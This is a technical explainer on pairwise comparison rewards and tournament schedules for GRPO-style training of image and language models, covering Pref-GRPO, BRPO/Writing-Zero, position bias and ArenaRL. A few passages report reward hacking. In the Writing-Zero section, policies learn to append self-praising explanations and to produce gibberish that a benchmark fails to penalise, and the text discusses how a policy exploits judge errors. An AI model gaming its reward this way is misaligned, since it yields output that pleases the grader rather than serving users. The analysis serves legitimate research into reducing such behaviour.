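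This explanation is incomplete, because dividing by s gives every group's advantages a standard deviation of one, whether they come from scores or win rates. Clustered scores make noise a larger part of each advantage, but they don't make the advantages larger overall. Win rates have the same weakness. If eight images are equally good and the verdicts are coin flips, the win rates still have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 when the images have a clear order. Dividing by s then makes the two sets of advantages equally large.

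To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. They used UnifiedReward-Think as the pairwise judge, while the comparison runs used reward models that score one image at a time. Their own benchmark, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts and uses another AI model to check whether each image meets specific requirements. The training prompts were generated by the same process as the UniGenBench prompts, so the older benchmark GenEval is a more independent test.

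| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

The fourth row is the most informative because it keeps the third row's reward model and changes only how scores become rewards. That change added 0.70 points on UniGenBench, a small enough gain to be chance. Switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.14 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the judge, but the table can't show whether the new judge did better because it compared images or because it was a better model.

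Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the switch to relative rewards the key stabilising factor, and their sample images give this some support. Training on HPSv2 scores made the images garishly oversaturated after about 160 steps, and training on UnifiedReward scores made them unnaturally dark. Converting the UnifiedReward scores into win rates greatly reduced the darkening, possibly because win rates limit the effect of outliers. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above the rest can get a standardised advantage of up to 2.65, but converting the scores to win rates first lowers that limit to 1.53.

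Pref-GRPO was also robust to random errors. When Wang and colleagues reversed each verdict with a probability of 10%, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This makes sense because the reversals change an image's expected win rate from w to 0.1 + 0.8w, which shrinks the differences between images by a fifth but keeps their order. Independent errors are the easiest kind to tolerate, however. A judge that always favours dark images makes the same error in every comparison, and averaging over opponents doesn't remove it.

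### Why the average is always one half

Each comparison produces one win, so the K candidates share K(K − 1)/2 wins. Dividing each candidate's wins by its K − 1 comparisons gives win rates that add up to K/2 and average ½. This holds whenever every pair has exactly one winner, even if the verdicts don't fit any ranking. It also holds if tied responses get half a win each. If they get nothing, any ties bring the average below ½.

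The rewards therefore don't measure the quality of the group as a whole. Four excellent answers have the same average win rate as four poor ones, so the average reward stays at ½ throughout training. Developers need another measure, such as comparisons with a fixed model, to tell whether the policy is improving.

This affects the policy update less than it might seem, because GRPO also subtracts the group mean from scalar rewards, so their overall level doesn't affect the update either. But win rates also discard the size of the gaps between responses, which scalar rewards keep. If three answers are equally good and the fourth recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, scores can single out the fourth, while win rates also have to spread the first three apart.

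Wang and colleagues tried adding a score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to the win rates. The UniGenBench score rose slightly to 70.02, while three measures of image quality and the UnifiedReward score fell slightly. An added score doesn't restore information about absolute quality, because GRPO subtracts that score's group mean too.

### What the policy learns to do

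If the average reward never changes, training can't be maximising it in the ordinary sense. Consider one response y. Its opponents are independent samples from the same policy, so its expected win rate is the probability that it beats a fresh response from that policy. Without the division by s, each update therefore follows the gradient of

P(y beats y′), with y from the policy in training and y′ from a frozen copy of it.

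After the update, the developer replaces the frozen copy with the new policy. The policy therefore learns to beat its version from one step earlier, and this opponent keeps improving. *REBEL* (2024) credits this procedure to Swamy and colleagues, who sample at least two responses, compare each pair with a preference model and use each response's win rate as its reward.

Ordinary GRPO does the same thing when K = 2, even with a scalar reward model. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that the mean is then halfway between the two rewards and the standard deviation is half their difference. The better response therefore gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether the rewards differ by 0.01 or by 10. As a result, training maximises the policy's probability of winning against the old policy minus its probability of losing.

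With larger groups, the sizes of scalar rewards matter again. Vojnovic and Yun show that, in the limit of large groups, GRPO maximises the expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the old policy's rewards. With win rates, however, the objective for two responses stays the same at every K. If the judge ranks the candidates consistently and without ties, s depends only on K, so dividing by it changes only the size of the update.

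Vojnovic and Yun also work out where training stops when GRPO includes its usual penalty for moving away from the initial model. For two possible answers and groups of two, the final probability of the preferred answer A is

π(A) = ½ [1 − β/γ + √((1 − β/γ)² + 4(β/γ) π_ref(A))].

Here β is the weight of the penalty, π_ref(A) is the probability that the initial model writes A, and γ is the probability that A wins a comparison minus the probability that it loses. Suppose A wins 60% of the time, so γ = 0.2, and β is 0.04, the default in a widely used library when they wrote. If the initial model wrote A half the time, the trained one writes it 91% of the time. If it wrote A only 10% of the time, the figure is still 82%. A modest majority preference thus becomes a nearly uniform habit. (The formula leaves out clipping, and describes a policy that has finished moving.)

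### Preferences that run in circles

Training against a copy of the policy gives different results from training on fixed rewards when preferences form a cycle. Suppose there are three possible answers, X, Y and Z. X beats Y because it is clearer, Y beats Z because it is more accurate, and Z beats X because it is shorter. No three scalar rewards can reproduce these verdicts. If every pair is equally common in the training data, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward, so training on those rewards doesn't push the policy toward any of them.

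The expected advantage from comparisons depends on the responses the policy currently produces. The last column below gives each answer's probability of beating a newly sampled response minus its probability of losing to one.

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 |
| Y | 30% | 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 |
| Z | 10% | 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3 |

Training moves the policy away from Y. Once the policy writes Y less often than Z, X loses more often than it wins, and Z starts to replace X. But Y beats Z, so as Z becomes more common, Y becomes worth writing again. The expected advantages are all zero only when the policy writes each answer a third of the time.

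That even mixture is a *Nash equilibrium*, here a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. Always writing X is not an equilibrium, because a policy that always writes Z beats it in every comparison. *RSPO* (2025) describes a Nash equilibrium as the goal of most methods that train a policy on preferences between its own responses. Swamy and colleagues call it a *Minimax Winner*.

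Aiming for the equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the last policy in training is close to it. Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested their method on problems with three options and a known Minimax Winner in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They ran 50 million steps and reported the average choice over the whole run, which can be close to the right mixture even if the policy keeps circling it. In the runs with a learned reward model, updating that model less often and encouraging randomness less made the policy settle early on a single, arbitrary option. The penalty for moving away from the initial model also helps. According to Vojnovic and Yun, Munos and colleagues showed in 2024 that a game with such a penalty has exactly one equilibrium, which their algorithm approaches.

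If a training group contains one each of X, Y and Z, the cycle means that every answer wins once and loses once. All three then have a win rate of ½ and an advantage of zero, even though the judge gave three clear verdicts.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a preference model that can represent cycles. It gives each response a position in one or more two-dimensional planes. With one plane, every response is a point on a circle, and response i's score against response j is

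s(i, j) = sin(angle of i − angle of j).

The preference model multiplies this score by a weight λ that depends on the prompt, then applies the logistic function to get the probability that i wins. With X, Y and Z spaced 120 degrees apart and λ = 1, each beats the next with probability σ(0.87), or about 0.70. The model processes each response only once, because it can compute all the pairwise scores from the positions.

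When there are several planes, each can represent a different aspect of quality, such as accuracy or length. Umer and colleagues average a response's scores against the rest of the group in each plane separately. They standardise these averages within each plane, so that no aspect dominates just because its numbers are large, and then add them up using the weights. Since s(i, j) = −s(j, i), the advantages in every group sum to zero. If one plane's share of the variation grows too much, a further mechanism reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the initial model.

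Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with groups of eight responses and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After three passes through the training prompts, its length-adjusted win rate was 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for GRPO using a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size trained on the same preferences. The GRPO run had peaked earlier and was getting worse, so comparing the two then favours the new method.

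The results provide little evidence about cycles. With a single plane, the win rate was 44.2%, only 2.3 points above GRPO with the Bradley–Terry model. A single plane can already represent the cycle of X, Y and Z, although Umer and colleagues describe the single-plane version as equivalent to using a scalar reward. The big improvement came with the increase from one plane to three, probably more from separating aspects of quality than from representing circular preferences. Standardising all the planes together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about four points, and switching off the monitoring lowered it by 3.7, which also supports this explanation.

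### One member of the group as the reference

Comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes at least 120 judge calls, but comparing 15 of them with the remaining one takes only 15. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this second approach in Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), an algorithm designed for creative writing. BRPO picks a random member of the group as the reference response. The judge reads each candidate alongside the reference, writes a critique, and scores both responses from 0 to 10. The candidate's reward is +1 if it scores higher than the reference and −1 otherwise. If the judge votes several times, the candidate must win every vote to get +1.

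BRPO uses these rewards as advantages, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation. A candidate's expected reward over all possible references other than itself is 2w_i − 1. BRPO thus estimates each win rate from a single opponent, and using one reference for the whole group increases the variance.

Jia and colleagues considered using a good response from an earlier training step as the reference instead, but it would soon become too easy to beat. Choosing a new reference from every group keeps it at the policy's current level.

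### Does BRPO's advantage really average zero?

Jia and colleagues argue that BRPO needs no normalisation because its advantages have an expected value of zero. This is correct for two different responses and one vote without ties. Either response is equally likely to be the reference, so the +1 that the better one gets in one case balances the −1 that the worse one gets in the other.

Ties make the average advantage negative, because each response gets −1 when the other is the reference. If a fraction t of comparisons end in ties, the average advantage is −t. Requiring a response to win repeated votes has a similar effect. Suppose the judge picks the better response 80% of the time and votes twice, independently. The better response wins both votes 64% of the time and the worse one 4% of the time. Averaged over the two responses, the chance of +1 is 34% and the chance of −1 is 66%, so the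 average advantage is −0.32.

The formula also compares the reference with itself, and Jia and colleagues include the result when they add up the group's rewards. If both copies get the same score, the reference gets a reward of −1. With 16 candidates, this alone lowers the average reward to −1/16. Scoring the self-comparison as 0 would avoid the problem.

An average below zero isn't necessarily harmful. If the shift were the same for every response, it would add variance but no bias, like a badly chosen baseline. But the shift from ties varies, because a response that closely resembles the policy's usual output will tie more often than an unusual response of the same quality. The −1 rule therefore favours the unusual one. Jia and colleagues also trained a version with two votes per comparison, which scored 3.86 on their own test, against 3.84 with one vote, so the lower average did no visible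 harm.

BRPO also discards groups in which nearly all the rewards are the same. It does this when the absolute value of the group's average reward is above a threshold, which Jia and colleagues set at 0.6. With 16 candidates, this means the rewards sum to at least 10 or at most −10. The filter is meant to avoid training on a reference that is exceptionally good or bad, or that contains a superficial pattern the judge overreacts to.

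To see how often that happens with a judge that makes no errors, suppose the comparison of the reference with itself scores −1. If the reference is the m-th best response, m − 1 candidates get +1 and the other 17 − m, including the reference itself, get −1, so the scores sum to 2m − 18.

| Rank of the reference | Sum of the 16 rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | −16 to −10 | dropped |
| 5 to 13 | −8 to 8 | kept |
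| 14 to 16 | 10 to 14 | dropped |

Seven of the 16 possible references lead BRPO to reject the group, so the random choice of reference alone makes it drop 44% of groups. If comparing the reference with itself scored 0, BRPO would drop six in 16. The sums for the groups BRPO keeps are evenly spaced from −8 to 8, so they average zero. In this idealised case, the filter happens to restore the property that Jia and colleagues claim. An individual group's sum can still be far from zero, whereas advantages computed from a group's win rates always sum to zero.

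The filter also removes useful information. In every group it keeps, the best four responses get +1 and the worst four get −1, so the policy can't learn what distinguishes the best response from the fourth best. Some of the dropped groups contain that information. For example, when the second-best response is the reference, only the best one gets +1. Subtracting the group mean of −0.875 would change the rewards to +1.875 for the best response and −0.125 for the rest, which is a sensible update. BRPO discards the group because, without a baseline, it would penalize 15 responses with the full −1.

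### How well Writing-Zero worked

Jia and colleagues applied BRPO directly to Qwen3-32B-Base, a model without instruction training, and called the result Writing-Zero. For comparison, they trained the same model using GRPO and a scalar reward model. They tested the models on their own set of 211 writing prompts, and scored the responses with a separate reward model that they say agrees well with people. Writing-Zero scored 3.84, compared with 2.83 for the scalar-reward run and 1.23 for the starting model.

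The order was reversed on WritingBench, a public benchmark, where the scalar-reward run scored 8.87 and Writing-Zero scored 8.29. Jia and colleagues dismiss the higher score because the scalar-reward run had begun producing gibberish, which WritingBench did not penalise. That seems a good reason to distrust WritingBench here, but the main comparison then depends on a grader that the team trained itself.

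Models trained on writing rewards often learn to append a passage explaining how well the text meets the request, which is more direct evidence of reward hacking. These redundant explanations had a mean length of 58 for Writing-Zero and 417 for the scalar-reward run. Whole responses averaged 1,292 and 1,872, so the explanations account for more than half of the difference in response length.

The human evaluation compared a different pair of models, which started from a version that already had instruction training. Across 166 cases, evaluators preferred the BRPO model to its scalar-reward counterpart 28 times, preferred the counterpart 18 times and rated them equal 120 times. The 28 to 18 split could easily be due to chance. The BRPO model's lead over the model it started from was much clearer, at 47 to 13.

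None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reference response, because the runs differ in both reward model and algorithm. The pairwise judge was less accurate than the scalar model on both of the team's sets of writing preferences (57.5% against 64.7% on one, and 54.8% against 62.8% on the other). It may have trained a better policy because its mistakes were harder to exploit, or because rewards of ±1 limited how much the policy could gain from any one mistake. It would help to separate these explanations if the scalar model's scores were turned into wins and losses against a random reference and then used for training.

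### Position bias

Any method that relies on pairwise verdicts is vulnerable to *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of its position in the pair. Jia and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of texts in both orders, and it scored the first text higher about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. Their own judge, fine-tuned on a selection of Claude's assessments, at first favoured the second text.

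Suppose a judge favours the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. If a developer compares all pairs of eight candidates and always shows the earlier-numbered one first, candidate 1 has an expected win rate of 0.6 and candidate 8 has 0.4. The numbering is arbitrary, so this adds noise to the training signal but no systematic bias. With BRPO, if the reference always comes second, every other candidate gets an expected advantage of +0.2. GRPO would remove that shift by subtracting the group mean, but BRPO doesn't.

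Randomising the order in which the judge sees each pair spreads the position bias over all the candidates without extra judge calls, although each verdict still depends partly on chance. Wang and colleagues' timing tests used 112 judge calls for four groups of eight images. This is one call for each of the 28 pairs in a group, so the judge saw each pair in only one order. Judging both orders takes twice as many calls but shows which verdicts depend on position.

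Developers can also train the judge to be less biased. Jia and colleagues used equal numbers of examples with the better text first and second, and the share of verdicts for the first text moved towards 50% during training. The share still varied between batches, so they gave less weight to correct verdicts for whichever position the judge favoured in that batch. If it chose the first text 60% of the time, correct verdicts for the first text counted 0.8 times as much and those for the second 1.2 times. This made the share steadier. A judge with a share of 50% could still be biased, favouring the first text in some kinds of pairs and the second in others. Counting how often a verdict changes when the texts swap places is a better test, though random inconsistency also adds to the count.

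### What to do with split verdicts

A developer who has each pair judged in both orders must decide how to score disagreements between the two verdicts. Suppose the two responses are equally good and the judge favours the one shown first 60% of the time. If the verdicts are independent, a candidate wins in both orders with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, loses in both with probability 0.24, and gets a split verdict 52% of the time. Scoring a split as 0 gives an average reward of zero. Giving +1 for a win in both orders and −1 otherwise lowers the average to −0.52. *Writing-Zero* leaves open whether inconsistent verdicts should earn 0 or −1.

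*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, labels a pair "Same" when judging it in both orders gives contradictory verdicts. It still compares each response with a reference from its own group, but replaces the ±1 reward with a graded score. The judge, a general-purpose model without special training, identifies the main differences between the two responses and writes weighted criteria based on them. It then rates the candidate against the reference on each criterion from −2 (worse) to 2 (better), and a program takes the weighted average of these ratings.

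For the question about the sky, suppose B is the reference and the criteria are a correct explanation (weight 3) and suitable language (weight 1). Answer A explains the sky as well as B does but in simpler words, so it might get 0 and 2, for a weighted average of (3 × 0 + 1 × 2)/4 = 0.5. D is wrong but easy to read, so it might get −2 and 1, for an average of −1.25. Unlike ±1 rewards, these scores can distinguish a small win from a large one. But the judge writes new criteria and weights for each pair, so 0.5 for one candidate may not mean the same as 0.5 for another.

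The final reward also includes checks that don't need a comparison, such as whether the response keeps to a word limit. Each check adds a fixed amount to the reward if the response passes and subtracts the same amount if it fails. These checks catch failures that the comparisons may miss because every candidate in the group shares them, such as breaking the word limit.

Jia and colleagues found that the share of pairs with split verdicts, which are labelled "Same", rose from about 30% at the start of training to 45% by step 70, then levelled off. On benchmarks, the same judge labelled only 6 to 21% of pairs "Same". They say this is because responses from one policy resemble each other more than typical benchmark pairs do. If every split had scored −1, the average advantage would have been between −0.3 and −0.45. Their system treats "Same" as a sign that the judge can't tell the responses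 apart, and drops prompts with too many such pairs.

They also tested the effect of comparison more directly than *Writing-Zero* did, with three training runs that started from the same model and used the same data. The run with a scalar reward model averaged 68.4 on five benchmarks. The run that used the rubric system to score responses separately averaged 69.4, and the run that used it to compare responses with a reference averaged 71.3. The last two runs used the same principles for judging, so the 1.9-point difference between them is a reasonable estimate of what comparison added. Most of the comparison run's improvement over the scalar run came from JudgeMark-v2, which measures how well a model judges writing and where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell from 82.2 to 81.2.

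## How does cost grow with the number of candidates, and can tournaments contain it?

For each prompt, the policy generates K candidates, the judge assesses them, and the optimiser processes every candidate again to update the policy. The compute for generation and updating is proportional to K. The compute for judging is also proportional to K if the judge scores each candidate separately, but it grows with K² if the judge compares every pair. Going from 16 to 32 candidates therefore doubles the compute for generation and updating, but raises the number of pairs from 120 to 496.

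If a program can check the answers, judging takes almost no compute, which helps explain why generation took up most of the training time that Nguyen and colleagues measured. A language model judge can easily use more compute than generation. Comparing all pairs in a group of K candidates takes (K − 1)/2 judge calls per candidate, so if a call uses a fifth as much compute as generating a response, judging uses more than generation when K is greater than 11.

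The table counts the judge calls for one prompt. The numbers in brackets are for judging every pair in both orders.

| Method | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 32 | Successive rounds at K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score each | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1 |
| One reference | 7 (14) | 15 (30) | 31 (62) | 1 |
| Seeded elimination | 14 (28) | 30 (60) | 62 (124) | 5 |
| Swiss system | 12 (24) | 32 (64) | 80 (160) | 4 |
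| All pairs | 28 (56) | 120 (240) | 496 (992) | 1 |

Seeded elimination compares every candidate with one reference to get a provisional order, then holds a knockout tournament. In the Swiss system, which is common in chess, all candidates play log₂ K rounds, each time against an opponent with a similar record. The second row gives the costs of BRPO, which Jia and colleagues designed to avoid comparing all pairs.

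Seeded elimination saves a larger share of comparisons as the group grows. It needs half as many comparisons as judging all pairs with 8 candidates, a quarter as many with 16, and an eighth as many with 32.

### What the counts leave out

A pairwise judge reads more per call than one that scores responses separately, because its input contains two responses instead of one. With 16 candidates, separate scoring requires reading 16 responses, seeded elimination 60 and all pairs 240, even when each pair is judged in only one order. If the judge writes a long analysis before its verdict, though, most of the compute goes into writing, and the number of calls is a better guide to the total.

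A listwise judge receives all K responses in a single call. Long inputs take a lot of computation because a standard language model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so part of the computation grows with the square of the length. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) compares ten candidates using video frames from several recordings of each. It uses a Swiss tournament of up to five rounds, which takes at most 25 comparisons instead of the 45 needed for all pairs. Each call contains the recordings of two candidates, however many candidates there are.

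Counts of calls also say nothing about waiting. With enough hardware, a developer can run all 120 comparisons of 16 candidates at once. The second round of a knockout can't start until the first has produced its winners, and the final is a single comparison that leaves most of the judge's hardware idle. (The system in *Reasoning Arena* (2026) avoids waiting for rounds by comparing each new response with three that have already arrived.)

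### A knockout finds a winner

The tournament that needs the fewest comparisons is a plain knockout. *Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo et al., 2025) uses one with a judge that reasons in writing before choosing between two responses. Candidates are paired at random, and the winners go on to the next round. Each comparison removes one candidate until one is left, so a knockout among K candidates takes exactly K − 1 comparisons. With 32 candidates that is 31, whereas K log₂ K would be 160. The logarithm applies only to the number of rounds, which is five.

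Guo and colleagues compared the knockout with all pairs on MATH, using each to pick one of eight solutions to every problem based on a judge's verdicts. For all pairs, they converted wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, and picked the solution with the highest rating. They also tried asking the judge about each pair eight times and taking the majority verdict.

| Method | Judge calls per problem | Accuracy, 7B judge | Accuracy, 32B judge |
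|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Knockout, majority of eight | 56 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| All pairs, majority of eight | 224 | 88.8% | 90.5% |

Here, making 32 times as many calls improved the result by about half a percentage point. But this test makes it easier to select a correct answer, because several of the eight solutions are often correct. If one correct solution eliminates another, the final answer is still right.

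Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, also report that losing a strong candidate in an early round is rarely a problem in practice. They use the calls saved by the knockout format to have several judges compare each pair, each on a single aspect such as logical soundness, and the majority decides. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, so with five aspects a knockout between eight candidates takes 70 calls, more than the 56 needed to compare all pairs in both orders with one judge. A general-purpose judge given the same number of calls did worse in their experiments.

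Training a policy is more demanding than picking a winner, because every candidate needs a reward. A knockout tournament with random pairings gives little information about the losers. With eight candidates and a judge that makes no mistakes, the second-best candidate has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, in which case it ties with the worst.

Guo and colleagues therefore did not use the knockout for training. They gave each of the eight responses four random opponents and computed Elo ratings from the results. This takes 32 matches, more than the 28 needed to compare every pair once. Two responses can each be assigned the other, so the 32 matches cover only about 23 different pairs on average. The scheme would save comparisons in larger groups. With 16 candidates, it would take 64 matches instead of 120. But *Think Before You Score* points out that any such shortcut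 makes a response's reward depend on the opponents it happened to get.

### Judge noise in ArenaRL

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a schedule that ranks the whole group without comparing every pair. They train agents (language models that use tools over many steps) on tasks with no single right answer, such as planning a trip within a budget. The usual approach to such tasks is to have a pointwise judge score each result.

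To see how informative those scores are, Zhang and colleagues took a group of candidates from training and had the judge score each one many times. Scores differed between candidates in a single round about as much as one candidate's score varied when the judge scored it again. The spread within a round already includes the judge's random variation, so hardly any of it comes from real differences between candidates.

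The published measurement covers only one example query, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse during training, because the candidates become more alike and their scores fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. Noise then makes up most of the advantage, which is similar to the illusory advantage that Wang and colleagues described.

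Averaging repeated scores can also reduce random variation. With eight candidates, seeded elimination takes 28 judge calls if each pair is judged in both orders. The same number of calls could score each candidate three or four times, and averaging those scores would cut the variance of the noise by about the same factor. Averaging wouldn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, but comparing responses doesn't necessarily remove it either.

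The judge in ArenaRL reads two candidates together, including their reasoning and tool calls, and scores each one. It then scores them again in reverse order, and the candidate with the higher combined score wins. If the judge gives a bonus point to whichever candidate comes first, each candidate gets the bonus once, so it cancels.

### Five ways to schedule the comparisons

Zhang and colleagues tried five schedules. The one that requires the most computation compares all pairs and ranks the candidates by win rate, and they treat it as the standard for the others.

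The tournament format that needs the fewest comparisons compares every candidate with an *anchor*, the one candidate that the policy generates by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The policy samples the other K − 1 candidates at random. Each of them gets its score from its comparison with the anchor, and the anchor gets the average of its own scores from those comparisons. Because the ranking uses scores instead of wins and losses, it can separate two candidates that both beat the anchor. But the judge never compares those two directly, so the ranking may miss small differences between them.

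A greedily decoded anchor should be fairly typical of the policy, whereas a randomly chosen reference may be unusually good or bad. The anchor is also used in training, with its own advantage. This breaks an assumption in the proof that leave-one-out is unbiased, because the greedy response is included in every group rather than sampled independently. It is unclear how much this matters in practice.

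Seeded elimination uses the anchor ranking to draw up a knockout. With eight candidates, the first round is 1 against 8, 2 against 7, 3 against 6 and 4 against 5, where the numbers are places in the anchor ranking. The winner of the first match then meets the winner of 3 against 6, and the other two winners meet each other. The top two seeds can therefore meet only in the final, whereas in a random draw the best two candidates would meet earlier three times in seven. (If two candidates have equal totals, the published algorithm lets the second one through, which in the first round is the lower seed.)

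The tournament ranks candidates first by how far they got, then by the scores they collected, including the score against the anchor. Seeding takes K − 1 comparisons and the knockout another K − 1, for a total of 2K − 2.

Double elimination also takes about 2K − 2 comparisons. It starts from a random draw, and a candidate drops out only after losing twice, so a single mistake by the judge can't eliminate the best candidate.

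The Swiss system eliminates no candidates. Each round pairs candidates with the same number of wins, and ties at the end are broken by the Buchholz score, the total number of wins by a candidate's opponents. Zhang and colleagues describe about log₂ K rounds of K/2 matches, or about ½K log₂ K comparisons, but their results table gives K log K, which is twice as many if the logarithm is to base 2. With eight candidates, the description implies 12 comparisons, slightly fewer than seeded elimination needs, while the table's formula gives 24, which is many more.

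### From ranks to advantages

Whichever schedule produced the ranking, ArenaRL gives the candidate in place m, counting from 1, the reward

r = 1 − (m − 1)/(K − 1),

so the best gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, as in GRPO. *ArenaFlow* (2026), a later method for training agents, takes over both the seeded elimination and this conversion.

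With eight candidates, the advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. The schedule affects only which candidate gets which advantage. Win rates give the same advantages when a judge compares all pairs without ties or contradictions.

A wrong verdict does more damage in a knockout than when the judge compares every pair. If the best of eight candidates loses its first knockout match, it can finish no higher than fifth, and its advantage falls from 1.53 to −0.22 or lower. Training then discourages the best response in the group. If the judge compares every pair and makes one mistake about the best candidate, it still wins six of its seven comparisons and drops at most one place. The extra comparisons partly protect against errors, and seeding a knockout provides only some of that protection.

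### Is seeded elimination as good as all pairs?

To compare the schedules, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with groups of eight, starting from a version already trained on examples of tool use. They tested the trained models on Open-Travel, their own benchmark of 250 Chinese travel queries, split evenly across five subtasks: finding places nearby, planning a route, comparing means of transport, planning a day trip and planning a longer trip. Two AI judges compared each answer with a baseline answer from a strong commercial model, and the scores are win rates in per cent.

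| Schedule | Comparisons at K = 8 | Finding places | Mean of other four subtasks | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 29.7 | 13.1 | 16.4 |
| One anchor | 7 | 41.3 | 24.4 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 43.0 | 24.6 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 52.4 | 24.6 | 30.2 |
| Seeded elimination | 14 | 69.9 | 23.2 | 32.5 |
| All pairs | 28 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 32.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded elimination estimates advantages with nearly the same accuracy as all pairs. The overall means of 32.5 and 32.9 support this only weakly. With 250 queries, each mean has a standard error of roughly 2.7 points, so seeded elimination could be a few points better or worse than all pairs. Double elimination is also within that range. Each schedule has only one score, and another training run could change the order.

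The breakdown by subtask also casts doubt on whether seeded elimination produces much more accurate advantages than a single anchor. If it did, we would expect it to do better on most subtasks, but nearly all the differences between schedules come from one subtask, finding places nearby. Averaged over the other four, the schedules are within 1.5 points of each other, and seeded elimination scores lowest. It beat the anchor at planning a day trip (34.9 against 31.1) but was clearly worse at comparing means of transport (22.9 against 30.9). A more direct test would be to rank the same groups by seeded elimination and by all pairs, and count how often the two orders agree.

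An independent experiment supports the weaker claim that comparing responses with one reference works less well than comparing all pairs. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with responses in groups of eight. The same model acted as the judge. The experiment compared four methods: scoring each response separately, comparing it with one random reference, comparing all pairs in both orders, and comparing all sets of three.

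On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard's second version, the win rates were 5.3% with separate scores, 6.3% with one reference, 8.5% with all pairs and 10.1% with sets of three. All pairs also beat one reference on creative writing (14.7% against 13.9%) and on the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval 2 (43.9% against 41.0%). Sets of three did worse than all pairs on both, so more judging didn't always help. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't test a tournament, so it's unclear whether one would have closed the gap with less judging.

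The Swiss system's weak result is surprising, given its reputation in sport. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) cites earlier research showing that it gives the best ranking for a given number of matches. The same study finds that only more rounds can improve the ranking further, and ArenaRL's version had three. Three rounds between eight candidates produce 12 verdicts. These have 4,096 possible combinations, too few to distinguish all 40,320 possible rankings, so even a judge that never made a mistake couldn't always recover the full order. Seeded elimination has more information because it also uses the judge's scores. A fairer test would give the Swiss system the same seeding or a few more rounds.

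Zhang and colleagues also tested seeded elimination with different group sizes. The mean win rate was 20.8% with two candidates, 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. Every step used eight prompts, so a step with sixteen candidates used twice as many responses as a step with eight. Some of the gain may come from this extra data, and a developer with a fixed budget would have to use fewer prompts to sample larger groups. Going from eight to sixteen candidates raised the number of comparisons per prompt from 14 to 30 with seeded elimination, whereas comparing all pairs raises it from 28 to 120.

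In the main comparison, ArenaRL reached 41.8%, while GRPO with separate scores reached 16.4%, no improvement on the starting model. On a second benchmark, where agents search the web and write a report, ArenaRL won 64.3% of its comparisons and GRPO won 25.2%. But GRPO's figure is based on very few answers, because only 17% of its attempts produced a valid report, compared with 99% for ArenaRL. The judge for the GRPO runs also saw only the final answers, while ArenaRL's judge saw the reasoning and tool calls as well. These results show that the complete method worked much better than the baseline, but not how much of the improvement came from the tournament.

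### Repeating the tournament

Another way to get useful rewards from a knockout is to repeat it with different random draws. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a candidate one point for each match it wins, adds up the points over T tournaments, and rescales the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. It adds another point if the response has the required format, and GRPO turns the final reward into advantages.

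A knockout tournament between eight candidates takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 judge calls. Running T tournaments between K candidates takes T(K − 1) calls, which grows linearly with K if T stays fixed. Four tournaments between eight candidates take 28 calls, as many as comparing every pair once.

Yang and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge reads four candidates at a time and picks two. With eight candidates, two calls leave four, and a third leaves two, which ends the tournament. This takes three calls instead of seven, but each call contains four responses, so the number of responses the judge reads only falls from 14 to 12.

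Repeating the tournament makes the points less dependent on the draw, but they still aren't win rates. If the judge makes no errors, the best candidate always wins three matches, while the second best wins 1.43 on average because the best may knock it out in any round.

| Candidate | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average points per tournament | 3.00 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |
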